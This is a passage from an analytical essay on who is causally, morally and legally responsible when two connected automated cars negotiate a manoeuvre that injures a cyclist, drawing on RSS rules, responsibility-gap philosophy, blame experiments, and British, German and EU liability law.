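The original rules measure distances along and across a lane, which makes them hard to apply at junctions, merges and roads without markings. Khayatian and colleagues replace lanes with the paths that connected cars send each other. A conflict zone is an area where two paths come too close, and the car that will arrive there first has priority. Because the first car might stop inside the zone, the other car must stay far enough back to stop before reaching it, even if it was accelerating until the radio message arrived. The other car does not need to keep this distance if the first car is moving too fast to stop before leaving the zone.

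Priority rules can also leave several cars waiting for each other indefinitely. To prevent this, each car identifies its own conflicts and shares them with the others, and the cars then determine which goes first. In simulations, all the cars remained safe when one or more slowed down or stopped unexpectedly.

Lin and colleagues also adapt RSS to connected cars by adding the radio delay to the response time. They assume a delay of half a millisecond and no lost messages. If car 3 had to wait 160 milliseconds for a reliable plan, as Sidorenko and colleagues estimated, its minimum distance would grow from 32.4 to about 37 metres.

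### When both cars kept the rules

According to Khayatian and colleagues' proof, a car that keeps the required distance will not hit the car with priority, even if that car brakes suddenly. If A and B had both followed such rules, they should never have been on course to collide. Either one of them had already broken a rule, or one of the assumptions had failed, perhaps because ice had lengthened a stopping distance. An investigator who used RSS would look for that breach or failed assumption first, and might find that a car had broken a rule several seconds before the cars exchanged any proposal.

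Suppose ice caused the crash and cars A and B both followed every rule. The rules for connected cars apply between vehicles that share their planned paths with each other, so they don't cover the cyclist, who was not sharing a path. Neither car is at fault under those rules, even though the cyclist was injured.

Mobileye's broader principles do cover people outside the exchange. B avoided one accident and caused another, but it did not clearly break the principle about avoiding accidents, which requires a car to escape when it can do so safely. Neither car had any information that the shoulder was occupied. The principle about limited visibility is more relevant. It could mean that B should have been travelling more slowly, or that a car may never use a shoulder it cannot fully observe. The result depends on how engineers turn "be careful" into a number. If their number allowed the manoeuvre,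 B followed the rules and nobody is at fault.

That result is not necessarily absurd, because any rule that allows cars to move at a useful speed also allows some injuries. But it means that following the rules cannot show whether they were good enough. Lin and colleagues themselves consider RSS "relatively rudimentary" for situations where cars must cooperate to avoid an emergency.

RSS can also assign fault to a car that did some good. Suppose B had wrongly stayed in its lane and collided lightly with A, which by chance spared the cyclist. B would be at fault for failing to avoid an avoidable accident. George and colleagues (2025) object that RSS treats departures from the prescribed response as faults even when they benefit other road users. They suggest using the RSS response as the normal move in their own method, which could then classify a departure as courteous.

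### What the numbers can feed into

In their 2026 paper, George and colleagues propose using the group scores to search large amounts of traffic data for encounters with problematic results, which people would then examine more closely. An error at this stage would waste some time or miss a case, but would not by itself make anybody pay.

A car could also use the scores to choose its next move. In their 2025 paper, George and colleagues let a simulated agent choose the action that restricted others least. Minimising the average restriction led to a different action from minimising the restriction on the worst-affected agent. The choice between minimising total harm and protecting the worst-off therefore arises again, even though the method was designed only to measure causes.

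Mu and Najib subtract a penalty from a car's reward in proportion to its share. Their worked example is unreliable because it sets the probability of a crash to 0 when neither car brakes, while the original junction example correctly sets it to 1. The original figures show that a penalty large enough to make one car brake could be too small for the other. Suppose that braking delays each car by one unit of time and that the crash itself doesn't affect the reward. The westbound car, which has good brakes, reduces its share by at least 0.48 if it brakes, so a penalty of about 2.1 units per point of share is enough to make braking worthwhile. The northbound car may reduce its share by only 0.08, and would then need a penalty of more than 12.5 units per point.

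The scores might also help to divide repair costs. In one of the 2025 examples, two agents collided and there was a separate set of scores for the damage to each agent, which is useful if one vehicle is damaged far more than the other. Courts have their own rules for dividing compensation and do not have to follow any of these formulas.

None of the numbers measures blame. The westbound car's share is 0.64 whether its brakes stayed off because of an unforeseeable sensor fault or because somebody programmed the car to save time at junctions. Most people would judge those two cases very differently. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility. George and colleagues treat causal contribution as a condition for blame and legal liability, and leave knowledge and motives to a separate assessment.

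Even if causal contribution is necessary for responsibility, a score of 0 does not completely clear a party, because the method can miss some contributions. A scores 0 towards the cyclist only because the method does not count radio messages. The parked van also scores 0, because it stood still, which is normal for a parked van. Yet its software withheld the information that could have kept B on the road.

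## Whether anyone is morally responsible

The people who built the parked van, car A and car B may all have helped to cause the cyclist's injury, but that is not enough for them to deserve blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which draw on Aristotle. A person must have been a cause of the outcome, must have been able in practice to choose not to cause it, and must have known enough to reasonably foresee what would follow. If a person meets these conditions, it is fair to ask them for their reasons. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people normally owe each other.

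The last condition, that the person did something wrong, is easy to forget. A surgeon who operates carefully and loses the patient was a cause of the death, had control over whether to operate, and knew that patients sometimes die. But the surgeon did nothing wrong, so nobody should blame them.

Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because such systems cannot choose to act differently. They say companies can be morally responsible, but hold that a company's moral agency is just that of its members. On this view, if M is to blame, certain people at M are to blame, even if outsiders cannot tell which.

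### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm done by a machine for which no person seems to meet the conditions of moral responsibility. Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Ordinarily, he says, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. Somebody who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that machines that learn can break this arrangement, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer controls what they do. Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007).

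Neither of them was writing about cars that negotiate. Applied to A and B, their combined argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody is to blame for a harm that they could neither control nor foresee.
2. The occupants of A and B were not driving, did not know about the plan and had no time to stop it.
3. The engineers at M and N did not choose this manoeuvre and could not have predicted it.
4. The cars themselves are not the kind of thing that anyone can blame.
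5. There are no other candidates.
6. Therefore nobody is to blame for the cyclist's injury.

Premise 2 is convincing about the moment of the crash. Matthias observes that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or that acts too fast for them. B's owner made earlier choices, such as buying and maintaining the car, but these have no obvious connection with the shoulder.

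The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, so its maker cannot remove them all in advance. Sparrow compares the programmers of such a machine to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

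This applies best to a machine that keeps learning after its maker releases it. If M installs one fixed version of its software in every car, it can first test that version in thousands of simulated shoulder scenarios. Wang and colleagues trained two braking programs that favoured different neighbours. Nobody intended this difference, but a simulation was enough to reveal it.

"Foresee" is also ambiguous. Nobody at N could have foreseen that this cyclist would be on this shoulder, but N's engineers could have foreseen that a car which uses shoulders it cannot fully see will sometimes hit somebody. A drunk driver cannot predict which pedestrian they will hit either, but people still blame them. Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote because a statistical forecast is no guarantee against a particular error. But blame for taking a risk depends on whether the risk was reasonable,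 not on such a guarantee. This case needs no new category of harm, because if N's rule for shoulders was reckless, the people who approved it are to blame, and if it was reasonable, nobody did anything wrong and the injury was an accident, much like the surgeon's case.

Sparrow supports premise 4 by arguing that blame implies the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires something that can suffer in a way people take seriously. A car cannot suffer in that way. He expects advanced weapons to resemble child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them but not enough to be responsible themselves, so he sees a gap in responsibility. He sees no gap for machines with little autonomy, because responsibility stays with whoever put them where they could do harm. He placed the weapons of 2007 in that group, alongside artillery.

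Cars A and B probably belong there too. They choose paths with great skill, but they score those paths by standards that people set, and they do not form aims of their own. On that view, Sparrow's own argument leaves M, N and the operator of A as candidates for blame.

### Risk-takers, supervisors and harmless gaps

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin examine several ways of holding users responsible in their 2015 article *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, including a duty to watch the road and intervene. They accept this duty only if the user has a real chance of preventing a crash, since it would be wrong to accuse somebody of fatal inattention when paying attention would have made no difference. The occupants of A and B had no such chance.

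Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin prefer to hold users of driverless cars responsible as a group, for example through a tax or compulsory insurance. Their reason is that every user exposes other people to some risk, and luck largely determines whose car eventually hurts somebody. Suppose a million owners each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring a cyclist in a given year. About ten cyclists will be injured, and the ten owners involved will have behaved no differently from the rest.

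This seems a fair way to pay for injuries, but it is little help in deciding who is to blame. Somebody who buys a driverless car because it is safer than their own driving has reduced the danger to cyclists, and it would be odd to blame them for buying it. The proposal also treats the risk as each user's choice. B's owner chose N's software along with the car, but had no say in what A's program would propose.

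In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that a driverless car acts under human supervision, so the people who manage it are responsible for what it does. To identify them, he asks who can start and stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who understands at least roughly how it works. For A, the answers are the fleet operator and M. For B, the answers differ, because the owner can start and stop the car but N understands the software and can change it.

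Nobody can supervise a manoeuvre that takes a fraction of a second, as Matthias would point out, but managers can be responsible without approving each action. A restaurant manager is responsible for the hygiene rules without inspecting every plate. The harder problem is that nobody manages A and B together. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow by placing responsibility for robots within the military chain of command, but M and N have no common superior.

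In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. He considers two possible reasons for concern, that gaps might have harmful consequences and that they might violate the rules of just war, and finds neither convincing.

Sparrow's concern about war does not apply to road traffic. He concludes that it would be unethical to deploy weapons if nobody could answer for their killings, because a just war requires somebody to answer for each death. Societies do not require this for traffic deaths. Matthias himself mentions accidents for which nobody is at fault, and says that society then shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

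Even if a gap did no practical harm, the cyclist would still have a reasonable claim to an explanation. Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted as they did. M and N could similarly explain to the cyclist why they allowed their cars to use a shoulder they could not fully see. They can owe that explanation before anyone has decided whether they are to blame.

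### When each maker's rule makes sense

So far, the case against M or N has depended on someone at one company taking an unreasonable risk. But when cars coordinate, each company's rule could be reasonable and the combination still dangerous.

Suppose both makers want their cars to avoid shoulders the cars cannot fully see. M's cars check the shoulder when they accept a plan, because the car that will drive there is best placed to look. N's cars check it when they propose a plan, because a car should not offer an option it has not examined. Each company assumes the other's cars work the same way as its own.

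| Proposing car | Accepting car | Which car checks the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| M | M | The accepting car |
| N | N | The proposing car |
| N | M | Both |
| M | N | Neither |

Each maker could test its own fleet for years without finding a problem. In the running case, M's car proposes the shoulder and relies on the accepting car to check it, while N's car accepts and relies on the proposing car to have checked, so neither does. If either company had used the other's rule, one of the cars would have checked the shoulder and rejected it.

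This could be a responsibility void, an outcome that a group produces but for which no single member is responsible. Unlike a responsibility gap, a void does not require a learning machine or an unpredictable program. Two human drivers who each assumed the other was looking would create the same problem.

Whether there is a responsibility void depends on what the engineers could have known. Both companies knew their cars would meet other makes, and either could have asked which car was supposed to check. If they never asked, people at both companies fell short of reasonable care, and there is no void. If they asked and received a wrong answer, whoever gave it is to blame instead. The strongest case for a void is one in which both companies tested mixed pairs thoroughly and missed a rare combination, but then it is also doubtful that anyone did wrong.

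Hein Duijf has argued that competitive decisions do not produce responsibility voids. He thinks voids among people who cooperate depend on uncertainty about the world or about what the others will do. Both kinds of uncertainty were present with A and B, since their sensors could not cover the whole shoulder and neither program had information about what the other had checked.

### Why a vote can leave nobody responsible

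Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have studied voids in group decisions, including those that philosophers call discursive dilemmas. In a discursive dilemma, a group votes on several criteria and reaches a result that its members would individually have rejected. Suppose that A, B and a roadside unit vote on whether the shoulder is usable, and the plan goes ahead if each criterion gets a majority:

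| | Is it empty? | Is it wide enough? | Is the surface firm? | Own verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Car B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| Roadside unit | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |

All three would have rejected the shoulder, but the procedure sends B there. No participant could have guaranteed a different result, because the other two could have outvoted it. Each maker can truthfully say that its own program rated the plan unsafe.

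In 2018, Braham and van Hees published a proof that any procedure of this kind that avoids both voids and fragmentation must be a dictatorship, meaning that one participant alone determines the group's decision. Fragmentation occurs when different parties are responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

The proof relies on the assumptions that all the participants act at the same time and that they assess the options against criteria fixed in advance. It also relies on the assumption that a participant is responsible if they did not take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the bad result, even if they could not have guaranteed a better one. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) summarise these assumptions.

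In traffic, a "dictator" could be a roadside unit that gives orders to both cars, like the one Wang and colleagues simulated. It would make responsibility easier to locate, but both cars would depend on one system that might have missed the cyclist too. Fragmented responsibility seems a smaller drawback than that dependence. If M's engineers are responsible for proposing a plan without checking it and N's are responsible for accepting it without checking it, the cyclist can hold two groups of people to account, each for a specific failure.

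The result does not apply directly to A and B, because they did not vote simultaneously on a list of criteria. One car made a proposal and the other replied.

### One car proposes and the other accepts

Jiang and Naumov study decisions of this sort, in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier ones have done. They count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if the agent had an action that would have prevented it *whatever the others then did*. This comes from the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. (They attribute the principle to Harry Frankfurt, who in fact stated it in order to argue against it.)

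The order of decisions can remove a responsibility void, because whoever acts last knows what the others have done and may still be able to prevent the harm. In their paper on higher-order responsibility, Jiang and Naumov give the example of road rules such as give-way signs and priority to the right, which determine who has to decide first and so allow a crash to be attributed to a particular driver.

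Suppose A can propose either using the shoulder or braking in both lanes, and B can refuse any plan and safely brake in its own lane. If A proposes the shoulder and B accepts, both are responsible in this sense, because A could have proposed braking in both lanes and B could have refused. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and see it as a problem because it lets each party blame the other.

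Now suppose that refusing is dangerous, because A has already begun a manoeuvre that needs B's cooperation. To keep the example simple, the outcomes are certain:

| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A proposes the shoulder | The cyclist is hurt | The cars collide and an occupant is hurt |
| A proposes the lanes | Nobody is hurt | The cars collide and an occupant is hurt |

If A proposes the shoulder and B accepts, neither car is responsible for the fact that somebody is hurt. Once A had proposed the shoulder, somebody would be hurt whatever B did. A could not have guaranteed safety, because B might have refused the lanes too. The table has the same structure as an example in which a prisoner is spared only if both a clemency board and a state governor agree. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have saved the prisoner alone.

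Jiang and Naumov deal with such cases by asking who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If A had proposed the lanes, either nobody would have been hurt or B would clearly have been responsible for refusing. A could therefore have prevented the responsibility void, so it is second-order responsible for the injury. M's program gave B a choice between two bad options, and the people who wrote that program should explain why.

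They prove that with *n* participants, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or lower. With two cars, then, somebody is responsible at the first or second order. This result can hold only if at least one combination of actions avoids the harm. When some crash is certain, as in the example of three cars with very short gaps, nobody is responsible in this sense at any order.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition leaves out two of the usual conditions for blame: whether anyone could have known about the cyclist and whether anyone acted wrongly. Jiang and Naumov describe a collision in which one author's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry behind him could not stop in time. By their definition the uncle alone was responsible, because he could have avoided the collision by driving on and the lorry driver could not have avoided it. Most people would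 blame the lorry driver for following too closely, and the driver would also be at fault under the RSS rules. The model leaves this out because it starts when the light changes, after the lorry driver has chosen the distance. An analysis of A and B that began with the first message would likewise leave out everything their makers had decided earlier.

Engineers can still use the method to search a protocol for situations in which nobody could have guaranteed a safe result. A small table is enough for two cars with two options each. Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient method exists for the general case, so a protocol for many cars with many options could be very hard to check completely.

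### The people who write the protocol

A common protocol could have settled which car checks the shoulder. If it did not, some of the responsibility may belong to the people who wrote or approved it. We can add them to the last example as a third participant who acts before either car. Suppose the protocol has no message for "both brake in our lanes". A can then propose only the shoulder, and somebody is hurt whatever B replies. Neither car is responsible at the first or second order, but the writers are responsible at the third, because if they had included the message, a later participant would have been responsible for any harm.

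A teaching text, *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"*, reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. It argues that when two cars can communicate, responsibility for a crash shifts from the drivers to the designers of the communication system, as long as the situation was normal enough that the system should have handled it. The drivers had good reason to leave the decision to their cars. In another scenario, an automated junction fails in the rain, and the commentary suggests that the junction should have switched to a four-way stop. The equivalent for A and B would be a safe default when neither car can confirm that a shoulder is empty.

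But "the designers" of a system like this include a standards committee, engineers at M and N, and perhaps a regulator that approves the cars or makes the protocol compulsory. The conditions for blame apply differently to each:

- **The committee** controls the message format and can foresee that makers will fill any silence in different ways. But if its standard is voluntary, it cannot force anyone to follow it, and it may have left a question open because its members could not agree.
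- **The makers** can add their own checks to an incomplete protocol. If their engineers sat on the committee, they also knew what it had left out, so they cannot plead ignorance.
- **The regulator** has the power to require a check. It has more to answer for if it obliged cars to accept certain plans, because M and N would then have had less control.

Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. If a committee never sees either company's software, instructing it to "make sure that coordinated manoeuvres are safe" would fail this test, but instructing it to "state which car must check the ground outside the lane" would pass.

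A protocol does not automatically relieve the companies that use it of responsibility. Blame, unlike causal shares, need not add up to a fixed total. If the committee carelessly omitted a rule and N noticed but did nothing, the committee's carelessness does not excuse N. But if the protocol plainly required the proposing car to check and M ignored that requirement, the committee did its job and M is the obvious party to blame.

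### Whom people blame in experiments

People can blame others who do not deserve it, so surveys cannot settle who is blameworthy, but they can show where public anger is likely to go after a crash. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the first one's mistakes, and each could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

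When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver. In the first two studies, the driver at fault scored 64 and 58 points more than the other, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was human. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crashes with a clear error | 786 | 16.9 |
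| 2. The same, with other types of car for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Crashes presented as news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues emphasise that the effect appeared in all five studies, but its size varied a great deal. In the representative sample it was only 2.6 points out of 100, while the same articles produced a difference four times as large among the online workers in study 4. The conclusion that people do not blame the machine more than the human in such cases therefore seems safer than the prediction that they will strongly blame the human.

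Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was present. In study 2, the machine's blame score was 75.6 when a fully automated car made a fatal mistake, 59.5 when the machine drove and a human failed to correct it, and 48.5 when a human drove and the machine failed to correct them. Porter and colleagues describe a related danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a wider failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. A and B had no human drivers, but B had an owner, whom the public could easily identify.

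In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier draft covering three of the studies, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) reported that participants assigned some blame even to people in fully automated cars. Awad and colleagues suggested that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility simply by getting in. That resembles Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument about risk, though participants may just have been reluctant to give anyone a score of zero.

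It is also unclear what participants meant when they blamed a machine. Awad and colleagues point out that people can say a forest fire is to blame for driving residents from their homes without thinking anyone should be punished. Participants rated the car and its manufacturer similarly, so some may have had the company in mind when rating the car.

Later experiments compared fully driverless cars with human drivers. In 2021, Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found that people took the difficulty of a situation into account when judging both, but blamed automated vehicles more, even in situations that were harder for a machine than for a human. If that holds for real crashes, the difficulty of seeing the shoulder would probably not reduce the blame on M and N by much.

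None of these experiments involved two cars that had agreed on a plan. The closest to A's position may be those by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who asked about crashes that involved a driverless car but were not its fault. Participants still held the car's manufacturer more liable than they held a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position. They were also more inclined to imagine what the driverless car could have done differently. Anyone who learned of A's message could easily imagine A sending a different one, even though A never touched the cyclist.

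## Who compensates the injured and who can be punished

The experiments measured opinions about blame, but a court would decide the cyclist's claim by legal rules, some of which do not require anyone to have done wrong. She would seek compensation for losses such as medical costs and missed earnings. She could base her claim on negligence, a defect in one of the cars, or a rule that makes someone pay simply because a vehicle caused harm. Which of these she can use, and against whom, depends on the country where B left the road.

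### Three grounds for a claim

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom a duty of care was owed. B's owner was not driving, so the owner could have been careless only by doing something like skipping maintenance or ignoring an update. The cyclist would have a better chance against N. She could argue that a reasonable engineer would not have let the car use a shoulder it could not fully see. To prove this, she would probably need N's internal test records and an expert to explain them.

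A negligence claim can succeed even though A never touched the cyclist, just as a driver who forces another car off the road can be liable for what that car hits. But A only proposed the shoulder, and B accepted, so the closest human equivalent is a driver who signals to another to go ahead. In the English case *Clarke v Winchurch* (1969), the Court of Appeal took a bus driver's flashed headlights to mean only that the bus would wait, not that the road beyond it was clear. M could argue the same about A's message. The cyclist could reply that A went further than the bus driver by proposing a particular path.

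Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. In many countries, the injured person does not have to be the buyer or show that the manufacturer was careless. The cyclist could claim against M for the program that proposed using the shoulder and against N for the program that accepted the proposal.

Strict liability applies even if nobody was careless and the vehicle had no defect. For road vehicles, it usually falls on the insurer or on the keeper, who runs the vehicle and pays its costs. The keeper of B is its owner, and the keeper of A is the fleet operator.

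| Ground | What the cyclist must prove | Claim over B | Claim over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody's carelessness caused the injury | N or the owner | M or the operator |
| Product liability | A defect caused the injury | N | M |
| Strict liability | The vehicle caused the injury | Keeper or insurer | Keeper or insurer, if A counts as a cause |

All three grounds require a causal link, so the claim over A's message normally fails if B's program would have taken the shoulder whatever A sent.

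### What makes driving software defective

American lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly fitted camera. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger, but a warning in B's manual would not have helped a cyclist on the shoulder. A design defect affects every unit built to the same plan. Most disputes about driving software will concern design, because every car running the same version follows the same rule.

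Courts use two main tests for a defective design. One asks what safety people are entitled to expect. The other, the risk-utility test, asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. To see how the second test works, suppose that N's cars face 1,000 emergencies like B's in a year, with these invented results:

| Rule for the shoulder | People outside seriously hurt | Occupants slightly hurt |
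|---|---|---|
| Use it if nobody is detected | 4 | 10 |
| Use it only if all of it is visible | 1 | 40 |
| Never use it | 0 | 120 |

Switching from the first rule to the second would prevent three serious injuries but cause 30 slight ones. A jury that thought N should have switched could find the first design defective. The test therefore requires a jury to weigh one person's harm against another's after a crash, just as whoever sets the priority weights must do beforehand.

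N might answer that human drivers in the same emergencies would have seriously hurt 15 people outside their cars. That would be a good reason to allow N's cars on the road, but it would not decide the claim, because the risk-utility test compares N's design with another that N could have used. A company with an excellent overall record could still lose a claim over one rule that it could have improved cheaply.

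The first test is harder to apply when each maker relied on the other's car to check the shoulder. People may be entitled to expect that a car can deal safely with other makes, but few have any expectation about which car checks what. The answer is clearer under the risk-utility test. If a second check would have cost little and delayed the manoeuvre only slightly, both designs could be defective, even though each worked perfectly within its own fleet.

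### Great Britain's insurer-first rule

In Great Britain, section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, so the injured person avoids most of this argument. According to the Act's official notes, compulsory motor insurance has aimed to compensate victims quickly and fairly, which becomes difficult when a machine was driving.

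If section 2 applied, B's insurer would have to pay the cyclist even if N had made no mistake and B's owner had maintained the car perfectly. A responsibility gap or void would not affect her compensation. The insurer could then claim against N or anyone else who was liable to her.

Her claim against A's insurer depends on section 8, which says that an accident "caused by" an automated vehicle includes one that it partly caused. The Act requires neither contact nor a minimum contribution. If A's message led B to take the shoulder, A arguably caused part of the accident. A's insurer might object that sending a radio message is not driving, but this objection seems weak because the message and A's braking were parts of the same plan to avoid the collision. The Act does not define causation any further, so a court would have to settle the point.

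The rule would not apply to the parked van that did not share its sensor data, because the van was not driving itself. The cyclist would therefore need to show negligence or a defect in the van's software.

Three other provisions affect how much the cyclist receives and who finally bears the cost:

- **Her own fault.** If she was partly to blame, perhaps because she rode without lights, a court reduces the sum. On a claim of £400,000, a reduction of a quarter would leave her £300,000. To make the comparison possible, the Act treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault.
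- **Missing updates.** An insurer may refuse to pay an owner who was injured because the owner had not installed an update they should have known was critical to safety. It cannot use this against the cyclist. It has to pay her and may then recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows.
- **Missing insurance.** Section 2 makes the owner liable instead of an insurer only for certain public vehicles that do not need insurance. If B's owner had simply let the policy lapse, the section would not help the cyclist.

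The 2018 Act's greatest limit is that it covers only vehicles on an official list. Goudkamp notes in a chapter on the Act that the section on insurers has been in force since 21 April 2021 and applies everywhere in the United Kingdom except Northern Ireland. In May 2026, the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still listed no vehicles, so the section had not applied to any car in its first five years.

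### London's robotaxis with a safety driver

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in automated Ford Mustang Mach-Es. According to Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*, the service started with fewer than 20 cars, and a safety driver behind the wheel can steer or brake if there is a problem. The companies still needed approval to run the cars without a safety driver.

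Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The London law firm Anthony Gold doubts that a supervised robotaxi meets this condition (*Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?*, 2026). It thinks the safety driver's role would probably stop the insurer-first rule from applying, though this depends on what the car's operating mode requires, not just on whether somebody sits in the driving seat.

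Anthony Gold's account of the conditions omits the list, which could settle sooner whether section 2 applies. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* distinguishes trials, which need a safety driver ready to take over, from the government's pilot scheme. Vehicles in the pilot scheme must be on the list, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road*. If a robotaxi runs as a trial and is not listed, section 2 does not apply to it, however little the safety driver has to do.

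Somebody hurt by such a car can still claim for negligence or for a defective product. The law firm Weightmans says the human driver in the London taxis remains legally responsible for the journey. If that driver looks away and the taxi hits somebody, the claim is much like any other against a careless driver.

If A were one of these taxis, its safety driver would have had a fraction of a second to understand and stop the plan it had made with B. A court would probably not call the driver careless for failing to do so. The cyclist could therefore fail in a negligence claim against the driver. She could also be unable to use the insurer-first claim, because a human was supervising A. Unless B's insurer covered her loss, she would have to prove a defect or a company's carelessness.

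The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will remove part of this problem by replacing the list with a system in which the government authorises vehicles that can travel safely and legally without anybody monitoring them. Under Schedule 2, an authorised vehicle will count as driving itself whenever it travels with an authorised automation feature engaged. An injured person would then keep the insurer-first claim even if the operator had kept a safety driver in an authorised car as an extra precaution. A car that still needed a safety driver could not be authorised.

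In June 2026 these parts of the Act were not yet in force. The permit rules for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, and the government consulted on the required safety standard from June to September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Anthony Gold expects the full set of regulations in late 2027.

### Germany's keeper liability

German law reaches a similar result through section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, which requires a vehicle's keeper to compensate anyone injured by its operation, whether or not the keeper or a driver was at fault. The only general exception is force majeure. German courts confine this to extraordinary events from outside road traffic, so a faulty message from another car would be very unlikely to qualify.

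B's owner would therefore be liable to the cyclist, who could claim directly from the owner's insurer. If an automated driving function caused the damage, the Act limits this liability to a total of €10 million for everyone killed or injured in one accident, twice the usual limit. The limit does not apply to a claim for negligence.

The claim over A also has firmer support in Germany. In a 2016 judgment on an accident without contact (case VI ZR 533/15), the Federal Court of Justice held that a vehicle's keeper is liable only if the way the vehicle was driven, or some other effect it had on traffic, contributed to the accident. Its mere presence nearby is not enough. Since B left the road to avoid A, the cyclist could rely on A's movement as well as its message, and her claim might survive even if A's log of the exchange had been lost.

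Since 2021, German law has also required a car that drives without a person at the wheel to have a technical supervisor. This is a person, usually at a remote desk, who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres that the car suggests when it cannot continue by itself. The supervisor does not have to watch each car constantly. The law presumes that ordinary drivers are at fault unless they prove otherwise, but it does not presume this of the supervisor. An injured person has to show that the supervisor was careless, for example because they ignored an alarm.

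The supervisor would probably not be liable for the shoulder manoeuvre, which was over before anybody could have reviewed it. The outcome would be different if B had reported a failed side camera ten minutes earlier and the supervisor had let it drive on. The keeper must have insurance that also covers the supervisor, so the cyclist's compensation would not depend on the supervisor's savings.

Keeper liability applies to ordinary cars with human drivers as well as to automated ones, whereas the British rule requires the car to be on a list of automated vehicles and to have been driving itself at the time. Under keeper liability, the cyclist can therefore make the same claim before anyone has established whether a person or a program was steering.

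### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has updated its rules on claims against manufacturers, the other route to compensation. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Member states must write the new directive into national law by the same date. The German cabinet approved a draft law to do so in December 2025.

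The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately. This matters more for a company that supplies driving software over the internet or runs a roadside unit than for B's built-in program, since a car was always a product. The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Its recitals give the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example, so a service that sends cars data for coordinated manoeuvres could well qualify.

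A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's foreseeable use, any ability to learn after its release, and the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it. Under the last factor, the court can examine how B handles a proposal from a car that has not checked the shoulder, because N could foresee that cars of other makes would send proposals to B. It can also examine how A interacts with cars of other makes.

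A maker can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anybody to discover the defect. This test is much stricter than asking whether N's engineers knew about the defect. A maker might try to meet it with Matthias's argument that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do, but the recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

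N is also liable for defects that arise after the sale, as long as it controls the updates. This covers defects that an update introduces and the lack of an update that was necessary for safety. A major update can bring an older car under the new directive, because the recitals treat a substantial modification as a new placing on the market. If N sold B in 2025 and substantially changed its manoeuvre software in 2027, the cyclist might be able to rely on the new directive.

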